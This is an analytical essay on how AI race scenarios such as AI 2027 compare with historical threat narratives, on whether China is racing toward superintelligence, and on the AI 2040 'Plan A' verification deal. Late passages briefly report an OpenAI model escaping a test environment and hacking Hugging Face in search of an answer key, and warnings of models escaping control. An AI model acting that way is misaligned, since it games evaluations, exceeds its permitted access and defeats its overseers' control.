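| September 1961 | 10–25 launchers | September 1961 |

Even the last figure was somewhat high. The estimators could monitor the missile's test flights, so they knew a good deal about it, but they knew almost nothing about how many the Soviet Union had built. In a draft briefing of February 1961, Sherman Kent, who ran the office that wrote the estimates, called the evidence "fragmentary and equivocal". He wrote that his colleagues would have preferred to give no numbers, but the threat was too serious and the Pentagon needed figures for its plans.

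American intelligence analysts reasoned that a lack of firm evidence of Soviet launchers did not mean that there were none. Kuiken used similar reasoning about China in 2025. The analysts also wrongly assumed that Moscow would build steadily because ICBMs were so valuable to it. Soviet leaders had decided in 1958 to deploy only a few of their cumbersome first missiles and wait for better ones. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake by boasting in public and in private talks with American officials. The US Air Force often argued for higher missile estimates than the CIA director's, and the Army for lower ones.

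The estimates were secret, but their gist and some of their conclusions reached the public debate. The columnist Joseph Alsop wrote about a coming Soviet lead, and John F. Kennedy made it a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign. Stoertz concluded that the estimates "contributed" to the crisis but did not cause it. He blamed the Soviet advances of 1957 and public comparisons of expected Soviet forces with planned American ones. His paper was the CIA's judgment of its own mistake, written partly to brief a new administration. But he was right about Sputnik, one of the 1957 advances, which alarmed people who had never heard of an intelligence estimate.

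Satellite photographs eventually corrected the forecast. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, looked at early ones and said in February 1961 that they showed no sign of a large Soviet effort. Better photographs arrived that summer, along with reports from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer spying for the West. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, this evidence conflicted so sharply with what analysts expected that they did not change their estimates at once.

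The United States kept building missiles. Eisenhower had already started the main programmes, including the Minuteman missile and the Polaris missile submarine. Kennedy expanded both in March 1961, a month after McNamara's remark, and did not cut them back after the September estimate. By 1967 the country had about 1,000 Minutemen. The supposed gap made the build-up popular, but it can't explain why the build-up continued after officials knew the gap was false. By then the Air Force, the manufacturers and Congress all had plans that depended on the missiles, a small example of what Rendall calls lock-in.

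In October 1961 the Pentagon announced that American nuclear forces were far stronger than Soviet ones. The next year Khrushchev sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba. Historians usually say he wanted to protect Fidel Castro's government and make up for Soviet weakness in long-range missiles. After the United States made him withdraw the missiles from Cuba, the Soviet Union built ICBMs rapidly, and by about 1970 it had roughly as many as the United States.

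This is the best historical example for critics of race scenarios. Americans' belief in a large Soviet missile force was false at first, but it helped to justify an American build-up, and the Soviet Union later built such a force. But the Soviet Union was working on better missiles before any of this, and would have deployed an unknown number of them whatever Washington did.

### *The Day After*

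On 20 November 1983, ABC broadcast a film in which nuclear war destroys Kansas City and devastates nearby Lawrence. About 100 million people watched it (Overpeck 2012, *Remember! it's Only a Movie!*). The film-makers had refused the Defense Department's help because the department insisted that the script blame the Soviet Union. Viewers see American missiles leave their silos and Soviet missiles arrive, but never learn who fired first.

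The public was already arguing about nuclear weapons before the film appeared. Hundreds of thousands of people had marched against them in New York in June 1982, and polls found that up to eight in ten Americans supported a freeze on American and Soviet arsenals, although about as many doubted that the Soviet Union would honour one. Campaigners obtained early copies of the film and organised viewing parties. Conservatives predicted hysteria, and doctors cleared their schedules for the next day to help distraught viewers, but telephone helplines stayed largely quiet. Powell, in a master's thesis, uses surveys to show that Americans' expectation of nuclear war had peaked in 1982 and was falling when the film appeared.

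Two teams of researchers surveyed people before and after the broadcast. Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, telephoned random national samples on the evening itself. They found that the film did not transform views on weapons or nuclear war. The one surprise was that it helped Reagan by making people rally round him, though many of the film's supporters had hoped it would embarrass him. The researchers also looked at messages to the White House, Congress and anti-nuclear groups, and found no new movement against the weapons.

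Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, found larger effects because they asked about different things. They surveyed households two weeks before the film and again afterwards. In the second survey, people were less confident that they could help prevent a nuclear war, less likely to expect to survive one, and less likely to want to. Even so, more of them said they intended to take part in anti-nuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film. The messages Crossen and colleagues examined suggest that few people acted on these intentions.

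Many of these changes also appeared in people who had not watched the film, which Schofield and Pavelchak attribute to the publicity. The film's effect is hard to isolate because the news coverage reached both groups and other events in those weeks could also have frightened people.

ABC's 1987 series *Amerika*, about the United States under Soviet occupation, was the hawkish equivalent of television that warned of the dangers of war. Ethics and Public Policy Center (1987) reports polls of the same people before and after the series. The share who thought the country spent too much on its armed forces fell from 45% to 42%, and the share who thought it spent too little stayed at 15%. The series seems to have changed viewers' minds about as little as television about the dangers of war did.

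### Reagan as a viewer

Reagan watched a tape of *The Day After* at Camp David on 10 October 1983, six weeks before the public saw it. In *Diary Entry*, Reagan (1983) called the film "very effective" and wrote that it left him "greatly depressed". Writers often quote these words but leave out his conclusion that the country must do all it could to have a deterrent and to see that there was never a nuclear war. The director had told journalists that ABC was spending millions to call Reagan a liar, but Reagan took the film as support for what he was already doing.

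Reagan's staff planned to persuade the public of the same thing. In *The Day After*, a White House memo of 3 November, Hopkins (1983) recommended that Reagan speak on television just before ABC broadcast the film, and advised supporters of a strong defence not to attack the network or quibble over the science. Hopkins accepted that the film was powerful and that it showed nobody could win a nuclear war. He wanted to move the argument from how terrible the war would be to how to prevent it.

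To show how easily this could be done, Hopkins sketched another plot for the same film, in which Reagan declares a freeze, the emboldened Soviet Union closes off West Berlin, and the crisis ends in the same destruction. In his diary entry for 18 November, Reagan described the film as "anti-nuke" propaganda that the White House was going to "take over", with Secretary of State George Shultz appearing on ABC straight after it. Hänni (2016) judges in *A chance for a propaganda coup?* that the administration's campaign succeeded.

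Some writers still credit the film with changing Reagan. Craig (2023), in *How a TV Show Changed the Cold War*, argues that it helped turn him from threats to diplomacy. The best evidence is a speech of 16 January 1984 in which Reagan stressed the superpowers' common interest in avoiding nuclear war. The political scientist Beth Fischer considers that speech a turning point, according to the Hoover Institution's *Reagan's Plan*. She attributes it to several shocks the previous autumn, including the film, a Pentagon briefing on nuclear war and a tense NATO exercise called Able Archer.

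Part of this was under way long before the film. In October 1981, Reagan had asked for the war plan behind the briefing. In March 1983, in the speech that called the Soviet Union an "evil empire", he also called for the eventual elimination of nuclear weapons. The Hoover essay argues that he had planned for years to build up American strength before negotiating, so the January speech was a change in his tactics rather than in his views.

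Slate's *Apocalypse Averted* (2021) gives more weight to the NATO exercise. Reagan was bothered by a report from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer working for Britain, that the Soviet Union feared a surprise attack. In the same entry in which he planned to take over the film, he wrote that the Soviets were "paranoid" about being attacked and that someone ought to reassure them. That day, he and Shultz discussed opening channels to Moscow.

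Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, argues from Warsaw Pact archives that Soviet leaders never thought the exercise was cover for an attack and never considered striking first. If Miles and *Slate* are both right, a mistaken belief about Soviet fear helped improve relations. The leaders in Merton's example make war more likely by believing it is inevitable, but Reagan believed Soviet leaders were frightened and tried to calm them. A mistaken belief about a rival can therefore make war less likely if it makes the rival seem afraid rather than aggressive.

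The film probably strengthened Reagan's existing horror of nuclear war, and he later compared the Pentagon briefing to it. But he sent new missiles to Europe on schedule after the broadcast, and more than a year passed before the two countries resumed nuclear arms talks. Overpeck finds no immediately noticeable effect on Reagan's foreign policy.

### Who had a use for the story

| Scenario | Main danger | Remedy it suggested | Best-supported effect |
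|---|---|---|---|
| *The Battle of Dorking* | A foreign invader and British complacency | Better defences | Years of public debate |
| Le Queux's stories | Germany and its spies | Military training and spy-catching | Helped to create the Secret Service Bureau |
| Missile gap forecasts | A Soviet lead | More American missiles | Support for a build-up already in progress |
| *The Day After* | Nuclear war itself | None stated | Fear and helplessness, perhaps some influence on Reagan |

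Scenarios that described a threat from an enemy and suggested arming had clearer effects on policy. The enemy alone does not explain this, since *Amerika* also had one and had little influence. The influential ones worked through people in or near government who already had a use for them. Le Queux had an ally in Edmonds, who wanted a counter-espionage service, and the missile forecasts suited the Air Force and a presidential candidate.

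*Situational Awareness* most resembles the missile forecasts, since Aschenbrenner also plans for the worst a rival might do and asks for things that companies and the armed forces already wanted. *AI 2027* combines a theft by foreign spies, which Le Queux's readers would have recognised, with a race ending in which the contest destroys both sides, as in *The Day After*. Better security at the laboratories is an obvious remedy for the theft, but readers have to find their own remedy for the race. Vance, like Reagan, took the warning seriously without giving up the reasoning behind the existing policy.

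These cases probably overstate what scenarios can do, because people remember the ones that seemed to matter. Most of the 300 spy novels changed nothing that anyone has noticed. Torigian (2021), reviewing Miles in *Article Review 1024*, points out that many of the best-known Cold War anecdotes are inaccurate. Stories about a novelist who invented a nation's secret service, or a film that ended an arms race, are good enough to be repeated whether or not they are true. There is also a bias in the other direction, because a scenario that made thousands of officials slightly more suspicious would leave no anecdote.

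AI's abilities are harder to observe than the earlier weapons, and its dangers are less familiar to officials. Analysts took four years to correct the missile forecasts, even though launchers, unlike an AI model's abilities, are visible in satellite photographs. Two days after *The Day After* aired, Reagan remarked that it had told people nothing they didn't already know about nuclear war. Few officials could say the same about losing control of a superintelligence, so a scenario about AI can teach them more and mislead them more easily.

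The weapons in these stories all stay under their makers' control. Hopkins could turn *The Day After* into an argument for deterrence because the governments in it control their missiles. An official who tried the same with the race ending of *AI 2027* would have to explain how a stronger American AI programme protects the country from its own AI.

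## How the race story is read in China, and whether China is racing

During the missile gap scare, American analysts were wrong about what Moscow was building, and the Soviet Union later built a large missile force anyway. Talk of an AI race would follow the same pattern if it started with a mistake about China and then changed what China does. Beijing does not appear to be racing to superintelligence, although several Chinese companies want to build AGI. Beijing has clearly reacted to American chip controls, but there is hardly any public sign that it has reacted to *Situational Awareness* or *AI 2027*.

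### The case that the race is a fiction

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh makes this case most fully in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He is more careful in a passage that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* reproduces, writing that the race narrative "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction", because a race needs at least two competitors trying to win. By writing "began", he leaves open the possibility that the story could come true. He had also reached this conclusion by 2025, before most of the Chinese statements that now bear on it.

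In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, Ó hÉigeartaigh contrasts Beijing's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. The Wire China describes an April 2025 law that promised private companies stronger protection and signalled looser state control. A government preparing a crash programme would more likely tighten control over its AI companies, though these reforms are recent and may not last.

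In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that the rhetoric has changed and that some people believe a race has started, but they don't think one has. Writing with Rendall a year later, they point out that neither the US nor China has the secrecy or technology controls of the nuclear arms race.

Chinese companies release many of their best models for anyone to download, along with detailed technical reports. A government that expected the first superintelligence to dominate the world would be unlikely to allow this. But giving models away is also a sensible way for a company that is behind to win users, and nobody knows whether Chinese companies would keep doing it if they were ahead.

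### What Beijing is paying for

On 16 April 2026 the House China committee held a hearing titled "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told members that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a general-purpose technology across the economy, and that their goal is not AGI. Their main programme, AI Plus, is meant to bring AI into factories, hospitals, drug discovery, schools and government offices.

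Chan described China as running several races at once. Its companies compete to make models cheaper to run, to get people at home and abroad to use them, and to put them into machines such as robots and cars. The Chinese robot maker Unitree said it built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Chinese models lag the best American ones by several months or more.

Spending figures support the same conclusion. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion in 2025, and the four largest American cloud and internet companies plan to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026. Chan said that if everything came down to computing power and a race to AGI, the United States would hold "the decisive advantage".

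The same Chinese spending can be read as racing or as industrial policy. *The three main doctrines* lists a Chinese investment of one trillion yuan in AI and robotics among the signs that governments are becoming interested in superintelligence. Chan mentions a $138 billion national venture capital fund with robotics among its main targets. This is probably the same fund, since a trillion yuan is about $138 billion. A government that expected superintelligence soon would be unlikely to invest in robots that need years of factory data.

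China's latest Five-Year Plan also makes robotics a priority. According to Chan, it calls for "extraordinary measures" to break through American-led export controls, especially in semiconductors.

This gives a rough check on *AI 2027*, in which Beijing's big push for AI begins in mid-2026. Chan testified shortly before that date, and nothing Beijing has announced since looks like that push. A secret programme is possible, though large data centres would be hard to hide.

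Chan's testimony also complicates the view that China is holding back by choice. He attributes China's approach partly to Beijing's priorities and partly to a shortage of chips and capital. If the shortage matters more, Chinese leaders may be unable to race, and selling them more chips could start the race that critics say does not exist. Their behaviour under export controls can't show which factor matters more.

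### Companies that want AGI

Chan acknowledged that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about trying to achieve AGI. Other Chinese companies have since gone further. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the AI company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement, the mechanism behind the intelligence explosion in *AI 2027*, "a very plain idea".

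The same blogger has the impression that Chinese AI companies now believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. This is one observer's view and could soon be out of date. If it is right, it matters for the doctrine in *Superintelligence Strategy*, which relies on each side fearing what a rival's superintelligence could do. Ó hÉigeartaigh asks whether mutually assured destruction would have worked if decision-makers had disagreed vastly about how destructive nuclear weapons were. A Chinese government that saw AGI as a better factory tool would not understand why Washington was threatening its data centres.

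The theft in *AI 2027* also has a real counterpart in distillation, in which a company trains a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic has attributed large distillation campaigns to several Chinese labs, including DeepSeek, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have documented similar ones. Chan called these campaigns serious but said that distillation can improve a model only so far, and that Chinese labs were also making genuine innovations. The companies question a model that its owner sells to the public, so they don't need spies. Distillation does help keep China close behind, so that part of the scenarios has held up better than the all-out push.

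Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, sees two barely controlled AI races, one among a handful of companies and the other between the two superpowers. He and Ó hÉigeartaigh disagree less than they seem to. China and the United States are obviously competing over AI, which Chinese officials treat as a matter of national security. *The three main doctrines* cites reports that Chinese AI leaders had been told to avoid travelling to the United States, in case Americans pressed them for secrets or detained them as bargaining chips. Ó hÉigeartaigh disputes a narrower claim, that both countries are trying to reach superintelligence first in order to dominate the world.

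### If a Chinese lead is dangerous anyway

Some people think Beijing's aims don't matter much. Matt Pottinger's argument against selling advanced chips to China, which compared them with submarine engines, doesn't depend on what Chinese leaders think about AGI. Chan's testimony partly supports this argument, because China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for attack and defence. A government can also change its aims, and it would then have whatever its companies had already built.

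*Against racing to AGI* reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI both say a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states such as China. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Anthropic researchers warned in September 2026 that increasingly powerful models could escape human control and even cause human extinction. Amodei called for slower development at about the same time.

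Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) replied that people should take Anthropic's warning seriously but not use it as a pretext for entrenching American labs or escalating the rivalry with Beijing. It left open whether a Chinese lead would be dangerous.

A better answer to Amodei, which also applies to Kuiken, would be that a democratic lead guards against a dictatorship's use of AI but does not by itself protect against an AI that nobody controls.

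Someone who accepts Amodei's view of a Chinese lead still has to ask how likely that lead is. In Katzke and Futerman's example, whether a state builds superintelligence itself depends on that estimate. Chan's evidence on spending and priorities should lower the estimate, at least for the next few years. So whether China is racing still matters, even to people who would fear its success whatever its motives.

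### Beijing's answer to the chip controls

China does have something like a Manhattan Project, but it is for semiconductors. Chan used the comparison to describe China's effort to build a chip industry that depends as little as possible on foreign suppliers. The effort is decades old, and in 2014 China set out to lead the world in all major parts of the industry by 2030. Chan said two sets of American decisions "kicked China's semiconductor efforts into high gear". The first Trump administration cut Huawei off from the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC and stopped the sale of the most advanced chipmaking machines to China. The Biden administration then imposed export controls in 2022 and 2023.

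Before 2023, Nvidia had at least 90% of the Chinese market for AI chips, and by 2025 Chinese companies had 41%. Chinese manufacturers hope to increase their output of advanced chips fivefold within one to two years, though Chan expects their individual chips to stay well behind Nvidia's. He concluded that US export controls had slowed Chinese AI in the near term but might speed up China's chip industry later.

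China's new chip factories are the strongest evidence for the critics' claim that one country's fear leads another to build up. The scenarios were published too late to have contributed, but the older race narrative could have. If Beijing ever decided to race to superintelligence, the factories would supply the chips it needed.

*The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) compares what the American government, Chinese state media and internet users in both countries wrote about DeepSeek in the months after it released R1, and shows how each side interpreted the same events. DeepSeek had trained R1 on Nvidia's H800, a chip with reduced specifications that Nvidia could sell in China under US export controls.

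Each government could cite DeepSeek's success as a reason to continue what it was already doing. American officials saw it as evidence that the export controls were leaking. In a report, a House committee accused Nvidia of skirting the controls and asked whether restricted chips were reaching China through Singapore. Chinese state media took DeepSeek's success to mean that the controls had failed. Xinhua, the state news agency, published an article on its website accusing Washington of trying to strangle Chinese industry and arguing that sanctions only force Chinese companies to innovate.

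Ordinary users were less interested in national victory. On the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu, engineers cheered DeepSeek but pointed out that it still depended on Nvidia's software. On Reddit, people discussed Nvidia's share price after the company lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day.

Liu and Widder argue that claims about a race lead governments to spend money, impose restrictions and set up institutions, and that people then cite these actions as proof of the race. Their comparison shows how officials and journalists explained the contest in public, which may differ from how planners think. Chan's account of Chinese industrial policy is better evidence that Beijing changed course.

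The comparison also complicates Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim that the stronger race stories come almost only from the West. Xinhua celebrated R1 as an "arrival out of nowhere" that had put China in the lead and left the United States following. This is the language of a contest between great powers, but the story is about breaking a blockade and doesn't mention superintelligence or world domination.

### American warnings in the Chinese press

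No Chinese official appears to have publicly answered *Situational Awareness*, *AI 2027* or the US-China commission's call for a Manhattan Project. Officials in Beijing may still have read them. But if a published American scenario had alarmed Chinese leaders enough to change policy, state media would have had strong reason to cite it as proof of American ambitions, as they did with the chip controls.

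Chinese media also pick up other American warnings quickly. On 8 September 2026, Axios reported that three Anthropic researchers feared that out-of-control AI could destroy humanity within the decade. Two days later the website of *Guangming Daily*, a Party newspaper, carried a *Global Times* story about the report with "Doomsday Warning" in the headline. The story accurately noted that the researchers were not describing an imminent threat. Cowhig (2026) translates it in *US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*.

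The Straits Times reported that these warnings had drawn attention in China, where policymakers were already preparing for some of the same risks. But Thorbecke (2026) writes in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that Beijing dismissed some of the warnings as "fearmongering" and saw the calls to slow AI as an attempt to hold China back.

Beijing had some grounds for suspicion. Anthropic favours chip controls, and its chief executive wants democracies to get to AGI first. If everyone slowed down in September 2026, American companies would still be ahead. *AI 2027* would raise similar suspicions in China, because its slowdown ending leads to an American victory. Americans who want Chinese officials to believe in the danger would be more convincing if their remedy required America to give something up.

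In mid-November, ten weeks after the Anthropic warnings, the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi* published an essay making a similar point. It warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with what people expect and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

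The essay is easy to overrate. It does not call for slowing down, and some readers think it expresses the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Some Chinese readers also read the key phrase more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence, which may not mean AI rapidly improving itself.

Even so, the essay presents the danger as one to all humanity, the framing Sears hoped would prevail. Because it is public, it can also add to the shared knowledge that restraint depends on. An American official who reads it in *Qiushi* has a little more reason to think that Beijing might want limits than one who reads only that Beijing called the warnings fearmongering.

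### What Trump and Xi agreed

Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a dialogue on AI as the seventh of eight outcomes. The two presidents met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders.

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
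| Regular talks (September) | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits | An "AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |
| Emergencies (September) | A communication channel for "SI incidents" | A communication channel for "AI incidents" |
| Limits on AI (November) | Trump: "joint guardrails" | Xi: closer coordination against security risks |
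| Human control (November) | People always involved in military decisions that use AI | AI always under human control |

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the White House's statement that both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's new term for it. Xinhua kept writing "AI". Trump uses the term for AI in general, so the American wording doesn't show that the two presidents were discussing the technology in *AI 2027*. It is also little evidence of whether Trump expects machines far more capable than people.

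The agreement on military AI is known mainly from the American side. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports it from a television interview Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, gave after returning from Shenzhen. China's official record of the meeting is short and, jacquesthibs writes, adds little detail. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) gives Xi's words about keeping AI under human control, which is a broader aim and includes no specific promise about weapons.

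Several nations have promised not to let machines make decisions about nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues think such promises could matter, because a race would tempt governments to hand over those decisions. But they doubt that every nuclear power would keep its word, especially one that was falling behind. They cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating the decision to launch.

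The announced terms don't limit training powerful models or building data centres, and don't provide for inspections. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the September summit produced no major breakthroughs. Analysts still valued the working groups it set up, because they could keep disputes from escalating. The two countries' armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. That memorandum may do more to prevent a war than anything the presidents agreed about AI, because it could help in a confrontation over Taiwan, whatever the cause.

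### Did the race story get in the way?

Race rhetoric did not block the talks. In September, Trump proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted in Rendall et al.), and within weeks he had agreed to a dialogue with China. Futerman's worry that the national framing closes off cooperation looks too strong here. But Aschenbrenner's doubts about a treaty on superintelligence remain untested, because the two governments have not attempted one.

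It is harder to rule out that the race story delayed an agreement on AI. In 2025 Paul Triolo wrote in The Cairo Review that competition between the US and China had impeded progress towards an international framework for safe AI. In June 2026 Ferguson still saw little sign of an arms control agreement. But the governments were also in dispute over tariffs, chips and Taiwan, any of which could have held up talks on AI. Triolo blames the competition, and it's hard to say how much of that competition depended on the race story.

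The race story may do the most harm to negotiations that have not started. A serious deal on superintelligence would probably have to cover chips, because they are easier to count than algorithms. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the leaders were friendly but that major disputes over AI chips and export controls remained. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists new American curbs on AI chips among the threats to the truce. American officials who believe a lead in chips will decide the century won't easily bargain it away, nor will Chinese officials easily stop building chip factories if they believe China faces a blockade.

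Fear of AI may also have helped bring the two sides together. The Anthropic warnings came about two weeks before Xi's visit, and Bessent worked on the incident channel in meetings with Chinese officials the weekend before it. OpenAI had also been disclosing cases of its own systems misbehaving. A channel for "incidents" is a natural response to such news, and both presidents later spoke of keeping people in control. Defenders of *AI 2027* can reasonably say they wanted governments to discuss this part of the danger. The timing fits, but the warnings that made headlines in September came from Anthropic's own staff, and a state visit takes much longer than two weeks to arrange.

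Rivalry may also have helped bring about the pact. Berkowitz observes that the pact acknowledges the two countries as serious competitors, and some people have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. Governments set up such lines with rivals they fear. American officials would have had less reason to want one if they had thought China was hopelessly behind or uninterested in powerful AI. An exaggerated idea of Chinese ambition could therefore have made both an arms build-up and a hotline more attractive.

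In Baliga and Sjöström's model, talks can calm a rivalry even without inspections if few leaders on either side want a confrontation. The evidence about Beijing's aims makes that condition more plausible for China than the scenarios suggest.

However, Berkowitz reports that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the new channel or what each side would tell the other. Neither government has said whether it would use the channel to report that one of its own country's models was working against its makers, as OpenBrain's model does in *AI 2027*.

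## Proposals for scenarios that do not feed escalation

*AI 2027* describes what might happen but doesn't recommend what to do about it, which the blogger Zvi considers one of the strong criticisms of it in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. In July 2026, the *AI 2027* team responded with *AI 2040: Plan A*, a project led by Thomas Larsen, in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The AI Futures Project's announcement, *AI 2040*, calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction".

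Kokotajlo hopes publishing it will make such a deal a little more likely. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), he says governments will one day consider options they now ignore, and that "by talking about them, perhaps we can make them be on the table". A story about a deal might help bring one about, if stories about a race can help to start one.

### How the deal works

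In this story, AI dominates the 2028 US presidential election, and the winner has five options in 2029. Kokotajlo explained on the podcast of the legal affairs site Lawfare that the president can race at full speed, slow down by a few months while staying ahead of China, buy more time by sabotaging Chinese projects, or try to shut down AI development everywhere. The fifth option, Plan A, is a deal with China for a slower build-up that each side can verify.

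The two governments forbid companies from letting AI systems rapidly improve themselves, because an intelligence explosion would make even a short lead very valuable. Companies must publish how they train their models, but not the models themselves, and customers' conversations stay private. Because the methods are public, companies in other countries catch up. In the mid-2030s, development pauses at systems about as capable as the best human experts, and those systems work on making superintelligence safe.

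The United States gives up its lead in algorithms, which Kokotajlo calls "a serious concession to China", but keeps an advantage in computing power. He thinks Chinese leaders probably don't currently take loss of control very seriously and believe time is on their side. He expects them to want a deal only if they come to fear the technology or realise they will not catch up.

A Chinese official would have less to object to in Plan A than in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, in which the Chinese government falls. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander describes how people in the scenario hand control of things like nuclear weapons to AI around 2040, once they are very certain that it is safe. The Chinese leader and the American president both keep making the day-to-day decisions. Alexander, who wrote a small part of the scenario, says its main rule is that America makes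 only good choices, but other countries have to behave believably, which includes cheating when it benefits them.

In places, Washington still comes across as wiser than Beijing. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), a critical review, quotes an episode set in 2031 in which a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning while people use it. Chinese regulators see no problem, but American regulators want a ban. The US president and Xi Jinping threaten and yell at each other until Xi agrees to a ban that binds both countries. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, Beijing keeps asking for a slowdown.

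### How cheating would come to light

The plan assumes that each government expects the other to cheat. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, so the two governments order these firms to supply only licensed customers, and send inspectors to check. Large data centres are hard to hide, and governments can find most of the other chips through sales records. Alexander reports the team's estimate that governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips this way. The chips then go to licensed sites, where the other country's inspectors install devices that monitor how the chips are used.

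That leaves 1.5% for a secret project. Kokotajlo guesses that with a tenth of the computing power, AI research goes about three times slower. By that rule, a project with 1.5% of a country's chips would move about seven times more slowly than one that had them all. According to Alexander, the team calculates that such a project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage, which is one reason to finish the work within a decade or two. But a secret project could also use everything the open ones publish. The 2031 episode includes this risk, describing the Chinese discovery as potentially "a huge gift" to hidden projects.

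According to *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a post by one of the plan's authors, the team worries more about the deal collapsing than about secret projects. Countries would keep building data centres during the deal, so if it broke down they might have a hundred times as much computing power as when it began. Kokotajlo thinks the race would then run about ten times as fast.

To prevent this, each country could switch off the other's new data centres. In case someone found a way around the switches, the United States would also build its new centres in Mongolia and China would build its in Canada, where the rival could easily seize them. The team calls this mutually assured compute destruction. It resembles the standoff in *Superintelligence Strategy*, except that the two countries agree on it beforehand and it covers only data centres built after the deal. Kokotajlo wants the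 destruction to be too costly to order lightly but unlikely to kill anyone or start a world war.

Chip smuggling could prevent the deal even if both sides wanted it, because a Chinese government that doesn't know where its chips are can't prove that it is complying. Kokotajlo thinks American export controls have probably made cooperation less likely, and would either enforce them properly or repeal them.

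### The odds

The team does not expect the deal to happen. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that individual team members gave it a 3–15% chance. 80,000 Hours reports 5–20% for Plan A "or something like it", and that looser description may explain the higher range. In August 2026, Lawfare's host said that Kokotajlo had raised his estimate for the deal from 15% to 18% and lowered his estimate for a full-speed race from 30% to 20%. He made the changes after an OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, apparently in search of an answer key.

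Friedman also reports that the team's own analysis found about a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. If that figure and Kokotajlo's 18% are both right, the chance that governments make the deal and keep it working for a decade is about 9%. Kokotajlo still sees roughly a 15% risk of total catastrophe under Plan A, which he compares to playing Russian roulette with everyone. He recommends the plan because he thinks the alternatives are worse.

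### A plan that assumes its own conditions

Friedman mainly objects that a story meant to stress-test a policy cannot simply assume the political change the policy needs. In Plan A, the president reorganises private laboratories and data centres and commits the country to a decade-long agreement, although Congress, the courts and the states all have a say. China opens sensitive research to foreign inspectors. Friedman argues that the plan gives the American government China's power to command industry and makes China as open to audit as America.

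Verification also has to develop quickly. Friedman says that, by the project's own assessment, many essential systems do not yet exist, but that in the story inspections are working worldwide in about three years. Alexander, who has recommended grants to organisations building the technology, expects development to take one to two years.

Kokotajlo agrees that the deal is unlikely, but thinks people underestimate how fast governments can change their minds. The Trump administration treated AI regulation as harmful, then intervened to stop the release of a Claude model that it feared people could misuse. The Soviet Union became an American ally only after Hitler invaded it. These examples show that governments sometimes reverse course in an emergency, but they are poor evidence that two rivals would keep inspecting each other for a decade after the emergency faded.

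Friedman's second objection is that shared fear doesn't settle who keeps the lead under a deal, and that the concessions that would attract Beijing are the ones Washington would be most likely to reject. The game theory models leave this problem out, because countries in them choose only between racing and holding back. Zvi reports a similar view from a commenter called Yishan, who thinks China might accept equality with the United States but not a deal that locks in American superiority. Plan A locks in an American advantage in computing power. Kokotajlo's answer is that negotiators can change the terms, and Zvi adds that the gains would be large enough to make a bargain worth finding.

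### Signing and then cheating

A commenter under a copy of the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that each country could always gain power by secretly building a stronger AI than the treaty allowed. The commenter thought fear of AI would not help, because frightened governments would set a lower limit and then break that one. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, and inspections change it only if they make cheating slow or likely to fail, which is why the hidden 1.5% matters so much. In the same discussion, a member of the project's team argued that a secret project with 100,000 chips would gain little while everyone else's AI was also advancing, but might gain a lot if the rest of the world had stopped.

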